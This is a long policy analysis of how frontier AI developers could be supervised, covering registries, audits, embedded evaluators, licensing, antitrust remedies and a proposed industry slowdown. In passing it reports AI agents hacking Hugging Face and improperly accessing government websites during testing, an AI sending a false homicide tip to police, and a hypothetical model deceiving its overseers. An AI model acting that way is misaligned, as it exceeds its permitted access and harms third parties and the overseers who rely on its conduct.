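Customers would do much of the enforcement. Commercial buyers of AI would have to check that a model was registered, much as employers already have to check that a new employee is allowed to work in the country. If officials suspended a registration, every buyer would have to stop using the model, perhaps within minutes if software checked the register before each request to the model. Customer checks would also work against foreign developers. Developers would pay for the paperwork, customers for the checks, and presumably taxpayers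 for the registry's staff.

This off-switch depends on customers, so it does little about a model used only in-house. Hadfield treats in-house use as an open design question. Registration would probably also have missed OpenAI's rushed tests, because the duty to register begins when a developer seeks to deploy a model, and the warnings came while OpenAI was still testing. A registry official might have noticed later that the list of tests was short.

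Still, officials cannot supervise models they do not know about, and a registry would give them staff who understood the technology. New York's register is a small step in this direction, but it lists large developers, not their models.

### Outside auditors

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that private auditors should check developers' safety and security claims and compare their practices with relevant standards. Such an audit would be closer to a financial audit than to an audit of power, but it would cover the whole company, including in-house models and how managers make decisions about safety.

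Depending on the audit, the auditors might study a model's internals, its training process, records of who decided what, and how the company divides its computing power between projects. They could also interview staff. To protect trade secrets, a company might show the most sensitive material to only a few auditors, on its own premises.

How much anyone can conclude from an audit depends on how far the auditors had to trust the company. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

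- **AAL-1** matches the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about particular systems.
- **AAL-2** gives auditors more non-public information, so that they depend less on the company's statements and can judge risks across the whole company.
- **AAL-3 and AAL-4** are not yet feasible. At the highest level, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

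They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and, soon, AAL-2 for the developers closest to the state of the art. They also want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds, and to expire automatically when those conditions change.

An AAL-2 audit would have had a good chance of finding the warnings at OpenAI, since an employee who had already complained to management might well repeat the complaint in an interview. But the auditor could not have ordered OpenAI to slow down. The full report would go to the company's executives and board, and only in some cases to a regulator. The public would get a summary or a redacted version.

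Another weakness is that auditors paid by the companies they audit have a reason to please them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and wait for a period before taking jobs at companies they have audited. They also suggest a non-profit "auditor of auditors" with government-approved standards, similar to the board that has overseen American companies' auditors since the Enron scandal. Some of the paper's many authors work for organisations that evaluate AI companies and could gain from the demand its proposals would create, although this hardly affects the argument that companies should not audit themselves.

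The proposal covers misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI, but not the influence of investors. An auditor who studied how a developer allocated its computing power might notice that an investor had pushed for an early launch, but would have no particular reason to report it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Parts of direct supervision already exist. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six people from METR, a non-profit that tests the abilities of AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to resident bank examiners. It cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

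OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, the research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. Each assessor has an agreed scope. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These are real concessions. According to Görgen, outside researchers at Transluce had already found that OpenAI's agents had accessed websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which OpenAI itself had not noticed. A supervisor may therefore be useful even to a company with nothing to hide.

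The METR staff at Anthropic seem better placed than OpenAI's assessors to find an unwelcome decision. Someone with an employee's access can come across a dispute about a launch date by accident, whereas an assessor with a fixed scope may never be in the meeting where it comes up. Anthropic's right to redact also sounds narrower than OpenAI's, because nearly everything at a developer is confidential in some sense. Much depends on how both companies use these rights, and it is too early to know. It would be a fair sign of trouble if an assessor said it had found something important but could not describe it even in general terms.

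The comparison with bank examiners makes Anthropic and OpenAI look more closely supervised than they are. No law requires either company to keep these evaluators, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. The evaluators also cannot give orders. An evaluator that published a very damaging report might worry that the company would not invite it back, and METR has more access to lose than most evaluators because it works at both companies.

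### Resident public supervisors

A government could supervise developers with its own staff. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a standing federal team for the largest developers, modelled on the Federal Reserve's. It would cover companies that have started training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Its rules would apply to in-house use as well as to releases.

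Federal examiners would check compliance (whether a developer follows its own published safety framework) and adequacy (whether that framework meets minimum federal standards). Private firms might eventually help check compliance, but the government would always judge adequacy itself. If such firms became common, each developer would have two for every type of risk, with the government choosing one. This is a sensible way to stop developers from picking only friendly inspectors.

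Developers would also have to file confidential reports every three months on how much of their own research AI had taken over, and report important changes within four business days. Developers send California summaries of in-house risk about as often, but the office that receives them cannot write further rules.

Under this kind of supervision, named senior officials could also order an immediate halt to a model's development, in-house use or release in an emergency. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of severe harm that was present or imminent. ARI expects the examiners to need dedicated federal funding. An obvious alternative would be to charge the developers, as bank supervisors usually do with the companies they supervise.

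Direct supervision would have had the best chance of any tool of both discovering OpenAI's rushed tests and doing something about them. Examiners who regularly read a company's internal safety reports would probably have seen the warnings. They could then have asked managers to justify the schedule, and the managers would have known that a poor answer might lead to a deeper investigation.

A few dozen officials cannot read everything that thousands of employees write, so they depend on the company to sort the material for them. Executives who want to keep a decision secret can discuss it in person where no official is present. Close daily contact also makes regulatory capture more likely, because examiners may come to see things as the company does or hope to work there. These problems affect every other form of regulation to some extent, and an agency that relied on yearly reports would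 know even less.

### Licensing

Companies can usually act without permission, but a company that needs a licence must wait until an authority agrees. The authority can refuse, attach conditions or withdraw the licence, and it sees whatever it requires applicants to submit. Applicants generally pay a fee. A licence can apply to a model, a company or a person, and this choice determines what the authority learns.

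A licence for each release would be a one-time approval. OpenAI would have had to submit its test results, but it would also have had a strong reason to leave out the complaints from staff. If the authority licensed the company instead, it could revoke the licence later, so the company would have to behave well between releases too. *Certified Safe*, the 2024 proposal for government approval, would cover development as well as deployment, which would involve officials before the model existed, when they would know least about it.

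Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, suggests that safety officers who sign off on important tests might need a personal licence, as actuaries and lawyers do. An officer who thought the tests were too hasty could refuse to sign and point out that signing might end their career. Their licence would still be valid at another developer, so losing the job would matter less.

The main drawback of licensing is delay. Hospitals would wait longer for better diagnostic models, and newcomers would wait to compete with established rivals that already had licences. An authority with too few experts might also approve nearly everything, in which case the licence would mostly help developers reassure their customers.

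### A self-regulator under a public agency

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for American brokers. The SEC supervises it and can change its rules. By law, brokers have to join FINRA and follow its rules. Thomas reports that Google and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, both proposed something similar for AI in the summer of 2026, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a plan for a body that would report to the SEC.

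Thomas gives the fullest design. The body's rules would bind every company with a model above 10^26 FLOP, and a government supervisor would control that threshold so that members could not use it to keep rivals out. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors on the board by two or three. A candidate for an independent seat would need majority support from both groups. If the body failed to write a rule that the supervisor had requested, the supervisor could write its own.

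The body's examiners would audit developers' work, from selecting training data to monitoring finished models. Models for in-house use would also have to pass safety tests. The developers' safety officers would form a committee that reports directly to the body's board, which would have given the worried employees at OpenAI somewhere outside the company to take their concerns. Rivals would also have a reason to support strict inspections of one another. The supervisor could suspend a model or impose large fines, while the body would handle lighter penalties, such as extra tests.

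Supporters say such a body could act faster than an agency and hire better people. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, which Congress is unlikely to pay a civil servant. A levy on providers of computing power would fund the body, and the providers would pass the cost on to their customers. This is the only tool discussed here that charges developers' backers directly. It would not remove their influence, since Google would pay the levy and still own part of Anthropic. The board's independent majority is partly meant to stop companies with such ties from voting together.

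The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, doubts that the arrangement would last. In the 1930s the chairman of the SEC said the government would keep a shotgun "behind the door" and hoped never to use it, but in 1975, after self-regulation had shown gaps, Congress gave the SEC much more power over the exchanges. The Cato Institute accepts that some of this was justified, but expects an AI body to similarly become, over time, a federal agency in all but name.

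The constitutional objection is more serious. Congress generally cannot give a private body coercive power without government oversight. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court concluded at a preliminary stage that FINRA probably could not expel a member through a fast procedure before the SEC had reviewed the case. An AI body that could keep a model off the market would have similar power. Courts would probably require more government review, which would reduce the speed that made the idea attractive.

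Thomas accepts that the supervisor must approve the body's rules and that companies must be able to appeal, so the design already gives up some speed. The Cato Institute would go further and divide the work among several private bodies, each testing for one danger under an agency that already knows the subject, such as the health department for biological risks. A federal testing centre would set a common minimum, and only the government could punish a company or block a model.

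Dividing supervision by type of risk would make each body less powerful and easier to challenge in court, but it could make a company's unwelcome decision harder to find. OpenAI's schedule, for example, affected all its testing. Separate bodies for cyber and biological risks might each see that their own tests had been brief, but neither would be responsible for asking who was rushing them. A single examiner for the whole company would be more likely to ask.

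Görgen reports that the leading developers, rather than wait for Congress, plan to launch their own standards body by early 2027. The body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would decide, among other things, how developers should report incidents. No agency would oversee it, though Thomas and the Cato Institute both consider such oversight essential.

### The White House accord

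The accord of 29 September 2026 contains its own auditing scheme. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), President Trump signed the accord with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, two of the most important backers, did not sign.

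The two-page text asks for four layers of control:

1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and stop it from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
3. An independent external auditor that also checks them.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems.

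The first layer covers training, which most product rules do not reach. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, note that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. The text leaves open whether the steps should later become law.

It originally had no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six companies agreed in early December that by 31 December they would form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. They are to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and aim to hold a board committee meeting by the same date. No date applies to the auditors' work, so a company could hire an auditor on 31 December and receive the first report years later.

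Duball found that officials had announced no way to enforce the accord. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, mentioned "consequences" for a company that breaks its promise but didn't name any. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports Trump's prediction that the companies will be "policing each other" because a disaster would threaten their businesses. That is true of disasters the public hears about, but the same threat gives a company less reason to reveal a near miss.

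In October the White House took a firmer line on incidents. Anthropic had disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to the police in Philadelphia and had interacted improperly with government websites. According to *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), Trump's AI task force then told companies that reporting such incidents and repairing the harm was "not optional". It is unclear which law would require this.

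The choice of auditor also matters. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the auditors. She runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits, so she would benefit from a rule requiring accreditation. But the question is a good one, because the companies choose their own auditors and the published terms do not require anyone to approve the choice.

Under the accord, an auditor who discovered rushed tests would report them to a committee of the developer's board. How much this helps depends on who controls the board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of Anthropic's directors, whereas directors at Meta and xAI's parent company depend on Zuckerberg and Musk, respectively, for their seats. The same promise therefore provides much weaker oversight at some signatories than at others, and an auditor would have to know who holds the votes to tell where it is weaker.

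### Has the government been blocking models?

The accord is voluntary, but ARI claims that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If so, the United States already has a kind of licensing without a statute.

The known cases support only part of the claim. Thomas, writing at the end of July 2026, describes the export controls on Anthropic in June and similar pressure that the White House then put on OpenAI. The government lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. Only the OpenAI case looks like informal blocking, because in the Anthropic case officials used a formal legal power to withdraw a model that was already on sale.

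Two interventions in about two months do not establish a regular practice, though they might have seemed regular to ARI, an advocacy group writing that summer. In September, OpenAI itself halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, as Rugaber and colleagues report. The next day, Trump promised never to "stifle" the technology. ARI's claim about the criteria is better supported, since the government does not appear to have published any.

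There may have been other cases. A developer that wants federal contracts has good reason to keep quiet about a phone call from the White House, and officials have no duty to record one. This secrecy is a serious defect of informal pressure as a form of supervision. The pressure can change a decision that a developer would rather keep to itself, but the government and the developer then both keep the matter secret. By contrast, under ARI's own plan, a judge would soon see any emergency order.

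### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress have made three proposals for supervising developers by law. According to the comparison by Hashim and colleagues, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None had become law by early December 2026.

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
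|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Representative Lori Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |
| Coverage | Frontier developers; the July text required a model above 10^26 FLOP and set spending and revenue tiers | Developers of advanced models | Frontier developers, who would also be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties |
| Evaluators | Government evaluations | Government evaluations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
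| Power to block | Yes, for dangerous models | Yes; no release of an advanced model without approval | Yes; the government could also limit how fast abilities grow |
| Owners and investors | The July text takes affiliated companies into account when deciding who is covered | Main provisions apply to developers | Main provisions apply to developers, but liability would cost their shareholders money |

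The MONITOR Act is the strictest about releases. Its central power is to license each advanced model, so it has the strengths and weaknesses of a one-time approval. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during testing, before the company would have had to apply for release. The evaluations might still reveal problems earlier, depending on when they began.

The revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding safety standards. An official who learned that a developer had cut its testing short would have no federal minimum to measure the testing against, and would have to argue that the model was dangerous. The absence of standards leaves developers free to find better methods, which is an advantage while the science is changing quickly. It would also make the regulator rely heavily on its power to block, and officials may hesitate to use such a drastic power over a missing test.

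Only the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies, so it has the best chance of affecting a decision like OpenAI's. Its liability rule could also help, because Hugging Face might be able to sue over a hack that OpenAI never intended, and Hugging Face's lawyers could then ask for the emails about the schedule. The emails would come out only after the harm, but executives who expect a lawsuit may be more careful about what they approve. However, most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start, so if Congress passed it in March 2027, the main provisions would begin in September 2028.

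That timetable is optimistic, because the sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills when the new Congress meets in January. They could then address developers' financial backers, which the current versions do not seem to do in any detail. For example, an evaluator inside OpenAI might hear that a large investor wanted an early launch. To check this, the regulator would need the power to question the investor and read its contracts with OpenAI. It would also need a duty to report its findings to someone other than the company's board.

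## Changing who holds control

Supervision limits what a powerful company does, while other tools would change how much power it has or give some of that power to somebody else. A regulator could read every contract between OpenAI and a large investor without reducing the investor's influence. After Anthropic cut off Windsurf, lawmakers could have limited developers' conduct by making them give customers three months' notice. Or they could have tried to ensure that a company like Windsurf always had several good suppliers, so that one developer's refusal hardly mattered.

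People who want to change the structure of the industry doubt that limits on conduct will last, because a company that keeps its power can use it to weaken them. The AI Now Institute calls the dispute over AI "a fight about power, not progress". It has argued since 2023 that checks on AI must start with concentration, but its 2025 road map begins with public campaigns on issues such as wages, prices and data centres. This order makes sense if no legislature will challenge the industry without pressure from voters. The institute notes that local opposition led to pauses in data-centre construction in the Netherlands and Chile. A general moratorium would limit the supply of computing power, but it might also help companies that already have data centres.

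*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, an article in the Yale Law and Policy Review, divides the industry into four layers (chips, cloud computing, models and applications) and argues that companies with power in the lower layers can favour their own products in the higher ones. It recommends rules that apply in advance, because antitrust cases can take years and American courts have narrowed the relevant doctrines over four decades. Like Ball and Ramakrishnan, it argues that the industry changes slowly enough to regulate.

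The article also suggests that competition could make AI less biased or more private, because customers may prefer such AI. But competition would have little effect on training runs that customers never see.

### Mergers by another name

Merger law lets an authority block one company from buying another if the purchase would substantially reduce competition. AI companies have found ways to gain much of the benefit of buying a company without buying it. After OpenAI's talks to buy Windsurf collapsed in July 2025, Google reportedly paid $2.4 billion to license Windsurf's technology and hire its chief executive and some of its researchers. Google bought no shares, and another start-up, Cognition, acquired the rest of the company.

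An authority can respond by looking at what has moved between the companies. In 2024 the British competition authority decided that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team, together with a licence to its technology, counted as a merger, which established that the authority could review such deals. It then cleared this one, letting Microsoft keep the staff, because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter.

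Lawmakers could make these reviews routine by requiring notice whenever a frontier developer hires a large part of a rival's research team, or a cloud provider takes a large stake in a developer, even one without voting rights. Start-ups would bear part of the burden, because their investors often count on selling to a bigger company. Merger control also does little about stakes that investors already hold.

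After a federal judge ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in online search, the US Justice Department asked the court to make Google sell its investments in AI companies, including Anthropic. Anthropic objected that a forced sale would make it harder to raise money. In March 2025 the department dropped the request and asked only for advance notice of future investments.

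In his remedies ruling that September, Judge Amit Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He ordered it to share some search data with competitors and barred exclusive contracts for distributing its search engine and Gemini app. Google kept its shares in Anthropic and has since bought many more. A developer that depends on a backer has an obvious reason to defend it in court, so Anthropic's objection does not prove that selling the shares would have been a mistake. But the department might have had to find Anthropic another backer.

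### Separating the layers

Structural separation bars a company in one layer of the industry from owning a business in another. Congress did this to the railways in 1906, when it banned them from carrying most goods they had produced themselves. A railway that owned a coal mine could otherwise have charged rival mines more or delayed their coal. A cloud company that trains its own models faces a similar temptation when chips are scarce.

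A strict version for AI would require Google to sell DeepMind and its stake in Anthropic, and Amazon to give up its Nova models and its own Anthropic stake. DeepMind would then have to rent its computing power, probably from Google. It would be in much the same position as Anthropic, with its own board and enormous bills from a few suppliers. Separation would remove Google's reason to favour DeepMind over other customers, but Google could still charge all of them high prices.

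Separation would also have drawbacks. Google designs its chips, data centres and models together, and separate companies would find that harder. Amazon and Google have put about $51 billion into Anthropic, and investors with no cloud capacity to sell might have offered less. A newly independent DeepMind would need its own revenue, so it might release models sooner than it does as part of a very profitable company.

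### Serving rivals on equal terms

A duty of equal service requires a supplier to accept any customer who meets published conditions, and to offer rivals the terms it gives its own business. It regulates conduct and leaves ownership unchanged, but its purpose is to make dependence less dangerous. Such a duty on developers might have protected Windsurf, provided that a developer could not invent a safety reason for refusing. It would still need to let developers refuse customers who were using a model for purposes such as hacking.

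Equal treatment is harder to define when there aren't enough chips for everyone. Suppose a cloud provider has 100,000 chips, its own AI team wants 70,000 and outside developers want 80,000. If everyone got two-thirds of what they asked for, the team would get about 46,700 chips and the outside developers about 53,300. But the next year, everyone would ask for more than they needed. A regulator would have to check the requests, or make the provider allocate chips by price and confirm that its own team paid that price.

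In December 2025, Italy's competition authority tried a duty of this type on Meta, ordering it to suspend its ban on rival AI chatbots in WhatsApp's service for businesses. Meta then exempted Italian phone numbers from the ban. In March 2026, under pressure from the European Commission, it offered rivals a year of paid access across Europe. The remedy worked quickly, but the dispute then shifted to the fee. This is presumably why the article in the Yale Law and Policy Review includes rate regulation among its tools. It also includes interoperability, which would make it easier for customers to move their work between suppliers.

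### The Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act imposes such duties on "gatekeepers", large companies that stand between businesses and their customers. For example, gatekeepers may not rank their own products above rivals' in search results, and they must tell the Commission about planned acquisitions in the digital sector. Fines can reach 10 per cent of worldwide turnover.

The Act covers a fixed list of services, including search engines, virtual assistants, operating systems and cloud computing. AI models and chatbots are not on the list in their own right. ChatGPT could still qualify as a search engine or a virtual assistant, and its search function would meet most of the numerical tests that make a company a presumed gatekeeper:

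| Test | ChatGPT's search function |
|---|---|
| The company is worth at least €75 billion, or had EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years | Yes, because of OpenAI's value |
| It offers the service in at least three EU countries | Yes |
| At least 45 million people in the EU use the service each month | Yes, about 159 million |
| At least 10,000 EU businesses use it each year | Probably, since websites in search results can count |
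| The numbers of users passed both levels in each of the last three financial years | Probably not yet, because OpenAI launched the function in October 2024 |

The Commission can also designate a company that doesn't meet the Act's numerical thresholds, after an investigation. It does not appear to have designated any chatbot or AI model by early December 2026. Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft are already gatekeepers, but only for particular services. The Act therefore applies to Google's AI where it is part of a designated service such as Android. In January 2026, the Commission opened proceedings on how Google should give rival AI services access to the Android features that Gemini uses.

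A designation for cloud computing would affect frontier developers more, because it would cover a service they buy. In November 2025, the Commission began investigating whether to designate Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses.

This law is different from the Digital Services Act, under which the Commission did designate ChatGPT on 31 August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* classifies ChatGPT as a "Very Large Online Search Engine". *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that OpenAI must now assess and reduce the search function's risks and pay for independent audits. Those duties may make ChatGPT safer, but they do not change OpenAI's market share or its dependence on suppliers.

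### Votes, seats and vetoes

Company law could change who makes decisions inside a developer without changing its size. One proposal is to give super-voting shares an expiry date. In 2018 an association of large American investors asked the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq to require newly listed companies to end unequal voting within seven years. If Meta had listed under such a rule in 2012, Mark Zuckerberg would have lost his extra votes in 2019.

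The US Securities and Exchange Commission probably could not impose this itself. It adopted a rule on unequal voting in 1988, but a federal appeals court struck it down two years later because Congress had not given the agency power over how companies divide votes. The stock exchanges, the states or Congress would have to act. If they did, most of Zuckerberg's power would pass to investment funds, which may be no more cautious about AI than he is.

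A badly drafted rule could also do harm. At Anthropic, a ban on all shares with special voting rights would remove the Long-Term Benefit Trust's power as well as the founders' power, and leave ordinary shareholders in control of the board.

In German companies with more than 2,000 employees, workers choose half of the supervisory board, although the chair, normally a shareholder representative, can break ties. Worker directors therefore rarely control a company, but they see its plans early and can object. At a frontier developer, they might have passed on the staff's warnings about rushed tests. But employees often own shares, and in 2023 most of OpenAI's staff sided with the chief executive against the board. In July 2026, however, senior employees of several developers signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asking for government help,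 according to Huamani (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Nobody can be sure whether worker directors would act more like OpenAI's staff in 2023 or the employees who signed the statement.

The public could have a veto through a "golden share", which lets a government block a few named decisions by a company. The US government obtained one in U.S. Steel in 2025, when it approved the company's sale to Nippon Steel, and can use it to stop certain plant closures. A golden share in an AI developer might let a government block the release of a model or the transfer of its weights abroad.

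State officials have come closest to doing this at a frontier developer. The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025. Delaware's attorney general agreed not to object on several conditions, one of which was that OpenAI keep a safety committee, under the non-profit foundation, with the power to halt a release. OpenAI did halt the rollout of a new model in September 2026, but it is unclear whether the committee was involved. The officials changed who could block a release, and they needed no new statute because OpenAI had begun as a charity.

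### Public computing power

A government can also build data centres and decide who uses them. In 2025 Britain opened a public supercomputer with about 5,400 Nvidia chips, and the EU has announced a €20 billion fund for several much larger centres. California's SB 53 set up a group to plan a public cluster called CalCompute and report by 1 January 2027, though the legislature would still have to fund the cluster.

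The article in the Yale Law and Policy Review supports such "public options" because they give smaller companies an alternative. It also suggests cooperatives owned by their users. For instance, a group of universities and hospitals could share a computing cluster and elect its managers.

The whole EU fund is less than 3 per cent of what Anthropic alone has committed to spend on computing. It could easily pay for university researchers to test models without asking a developer's permission, but it is far too small to end a frontier developer's dependence on Amazon or Google. Most of the money would go to Nvidia, the main chipmaker, so public computing could make Nvidia richer while weakening the cloud companies.

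### More rivals, less restraint

Suppose that several developers each promise to stop training if a model starts deceiving its overseers. If each has a 90 per cent chance of keeping the promise, and their choices are independent, the chance that all of them keep it is 59 per cent with five developers and 35 per cent with ten. A tool that doubled the number of frontier developers would make each of them less powerful, but it would also make it more likely that at least one would break its promise.

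The independence assumption is doubtful, because developers watch each other. If one breaks the promise, the rest will feel more pressure to do the same, and each additional rival leaves a careful company with less of a lead to give up. But a company with no rivals might never have to make such a promise, and if it did, nobody outside would have the skill to tell whether it had kept it. Rivals also hire each other's unhappy employees and have good reason to publicise each other's accidents.

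The conflict arises with tools that make it easier to enter the market, such as equal access to chips. It hardly arises with votes, seats and vetoes, which change who decides at each developer but not how many developers there are. Licensing has the opposite problem, since it can slow everyone down but favours companies that already have licences.

### The September slowdown

On 12 September 2026, Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for developers to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). Amodei's reasons were that AI was increasingly speeding up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. The essay proposed evaluators inside every frontier developer, then common safety standards and limits on speed across democratic countries, and finally talks with authoritarian governments.

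Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis all endorsed the idea within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) found that others in the industry disliked the suggestion that companies could not ensure safety on their own.

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise between competitors to improve their products more slowly looks a lot like such an agreement. Safety is a weak defence. In 1978 an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected the argument because the law does not let an industry decide that competition itself is harmful. Felstead (2026) warned in June, in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to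 Pause?*, that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause.

Four subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company six days after the essay appeared. Huamani reports that they argue the companies agreed to slow down and that paying customers will get less for their money. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own or asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

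To win, they would have to show that there was an agreement. Three executives publicly praising a fourth's essay is weak evidence, especially as the essay said some forms of coordination would need government support. The case would be much stronger if the companies had privately settled on dates or limits.

Amodei had asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", and thought the government need not take part in them. Customers could still sue even if an agency promised not to prosecute, so the companies would need a defence written into law. The Defense Production Act offers one for some voluntary agreements, if officials sponsor and supervise them and the attorney general reviews their effect on competition. It seems reasonable to require officials to be present when rivals discuss how fast to build their products.

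Few people in power wanted to grant the waiver. Senator Josh Hawley said "there is no world" in which he would agree to one. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that, in his personal opinion, everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption together (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that by October, companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, which went further than what Amodei's essay had described.

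Critics of big technology companies, who rarely agree with the administration, agreed with it on this. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request "a ruse". *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. From the right, the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compared safety rules of this kind to letting drug companies design the approval process for generic versions of their own drugs.

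Whether a slowdown protects the leader depends on its form. Suppose one developer's best model scores 100 on a test of ability and a rival's scores 80. If each may improve by 10 points a year, they will score 120 and 100 after two years, keeping the leader 20 points ahead. If there is instead a ceiling of 110 and the rival can improve by 15 points a year, both will score 110 after two years. Amodei wrote that coordination would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which sounds closer to the limit on yearly improvement. A company that wanted to dispel the suspicion that it supports a slowdown to protect its lead could ask for a ceiling.

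Neither collusion nor conscience fully explains how the companies have behaved since then. David Sacks had dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, saying that otherwise "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". OpenAI did pause the training of its most capable models that month and put off its stock market listing, citing safety work. Altman also said the company did not need an exemption to begin. OpenAI gave something up by taking these steps, and a company that only wanted to protect its position would probably have waited for its rivals. However, a temporary pause by one company is much less than the industry-wide limits Amodei had proposed.

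The White House chose a different course, and an accord followed on 29 September. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The FTC's consumer inquiry became public a day later (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). Neither the accord nor the inquiry dealt with how fast companies should go.

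In November, Amodei turned to legislation that would include speed limits on AI that builds its own successors (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). Legislation avoids most of the antitrust problem, because companies are allowed to lobby for a law and obey it together. It also makes the monopoly question easier to address openly. Congress could apply a limit only to the largest developers, choose between a ceiling and a yearly rate, and let the limit expire unless renewed. The law would not bind companies in China, and Amodei accepts that American developers can slow down only by as much as their lead.

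### Power in government hands

Most of these tools give officials more power over AI, and officials can abuse it. A president with a golden share could block a model because it gave unflattering answers about the president. An agency that allocates public computing power could turn away researchers who had criticised it. A government that can grant or withdraw an antitrust exemption can ask for favours in return, perhaps without leaving a written record.

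The worry has some basis, since a federal judge has found that the government unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The AI Now Institute gives another example from 2025, when Elon Musk worked for the Trump administration and his cost-cutting team, DOGE, used AI to look for cuts in federal agencies. The institute argues that the real purpose was to dismantle public services and centralise power, and that the team's access to government data could have benefited Musk's own companies. The purpose is open to dispute, but a developer's owner did hold public power. Moving control from companies to the government would do little good if the same person held power in both.

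Rules that apply automatically, such as an expiry date for super-voting shares or a published price for computing, are safer than vetoes and exemptions because they leave officials less to bargain with. Officials who use vetoes or grant exemptions should have to give written reasons, be subject to a quick appeal in court and have no stake in the industry. An independent board with fixed terms could allocate public computing power by published criteria. These safeguards cause delays, which matter little for a share structure but are serious when an AI model has to be stopped immediately. In that case, a short emergency order that soon needs a court's approval, as in ARI's plan, is better than a golden share with no time limit.

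## Does the audit have to come first?

Congress could adopt nearly all of these tools, from a register of models to a short emergency order, without first finding out who controls the leading developers. Critics who call an audit of power a precondition for regulation seem to think doing so would be a mistake, but "precondition" can mean several things.

### Three meanings of "precondition"

On a strict reading, lawmakers should pass no rules for AI companies until an audit is complete. On a practical reading, they can pass rules without an audit, but those rules will fail. On a parallel reading, the audit and the rules should proceed at the same time.

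Nobody appears to have argued for the strict reading in print. Marietje Schaake's column for the Stanford Cyber Policy Center comes closest with its title, "There can be no AI regulation without corporate transparency", but transparency is not the same as an audit of power. In a podcast interview for Robin AI, a legal software company, Schaake complained of "a lot of guessing" and of depending on whatever the companies choose to share. Regulation that required them to share more would address this complaint.

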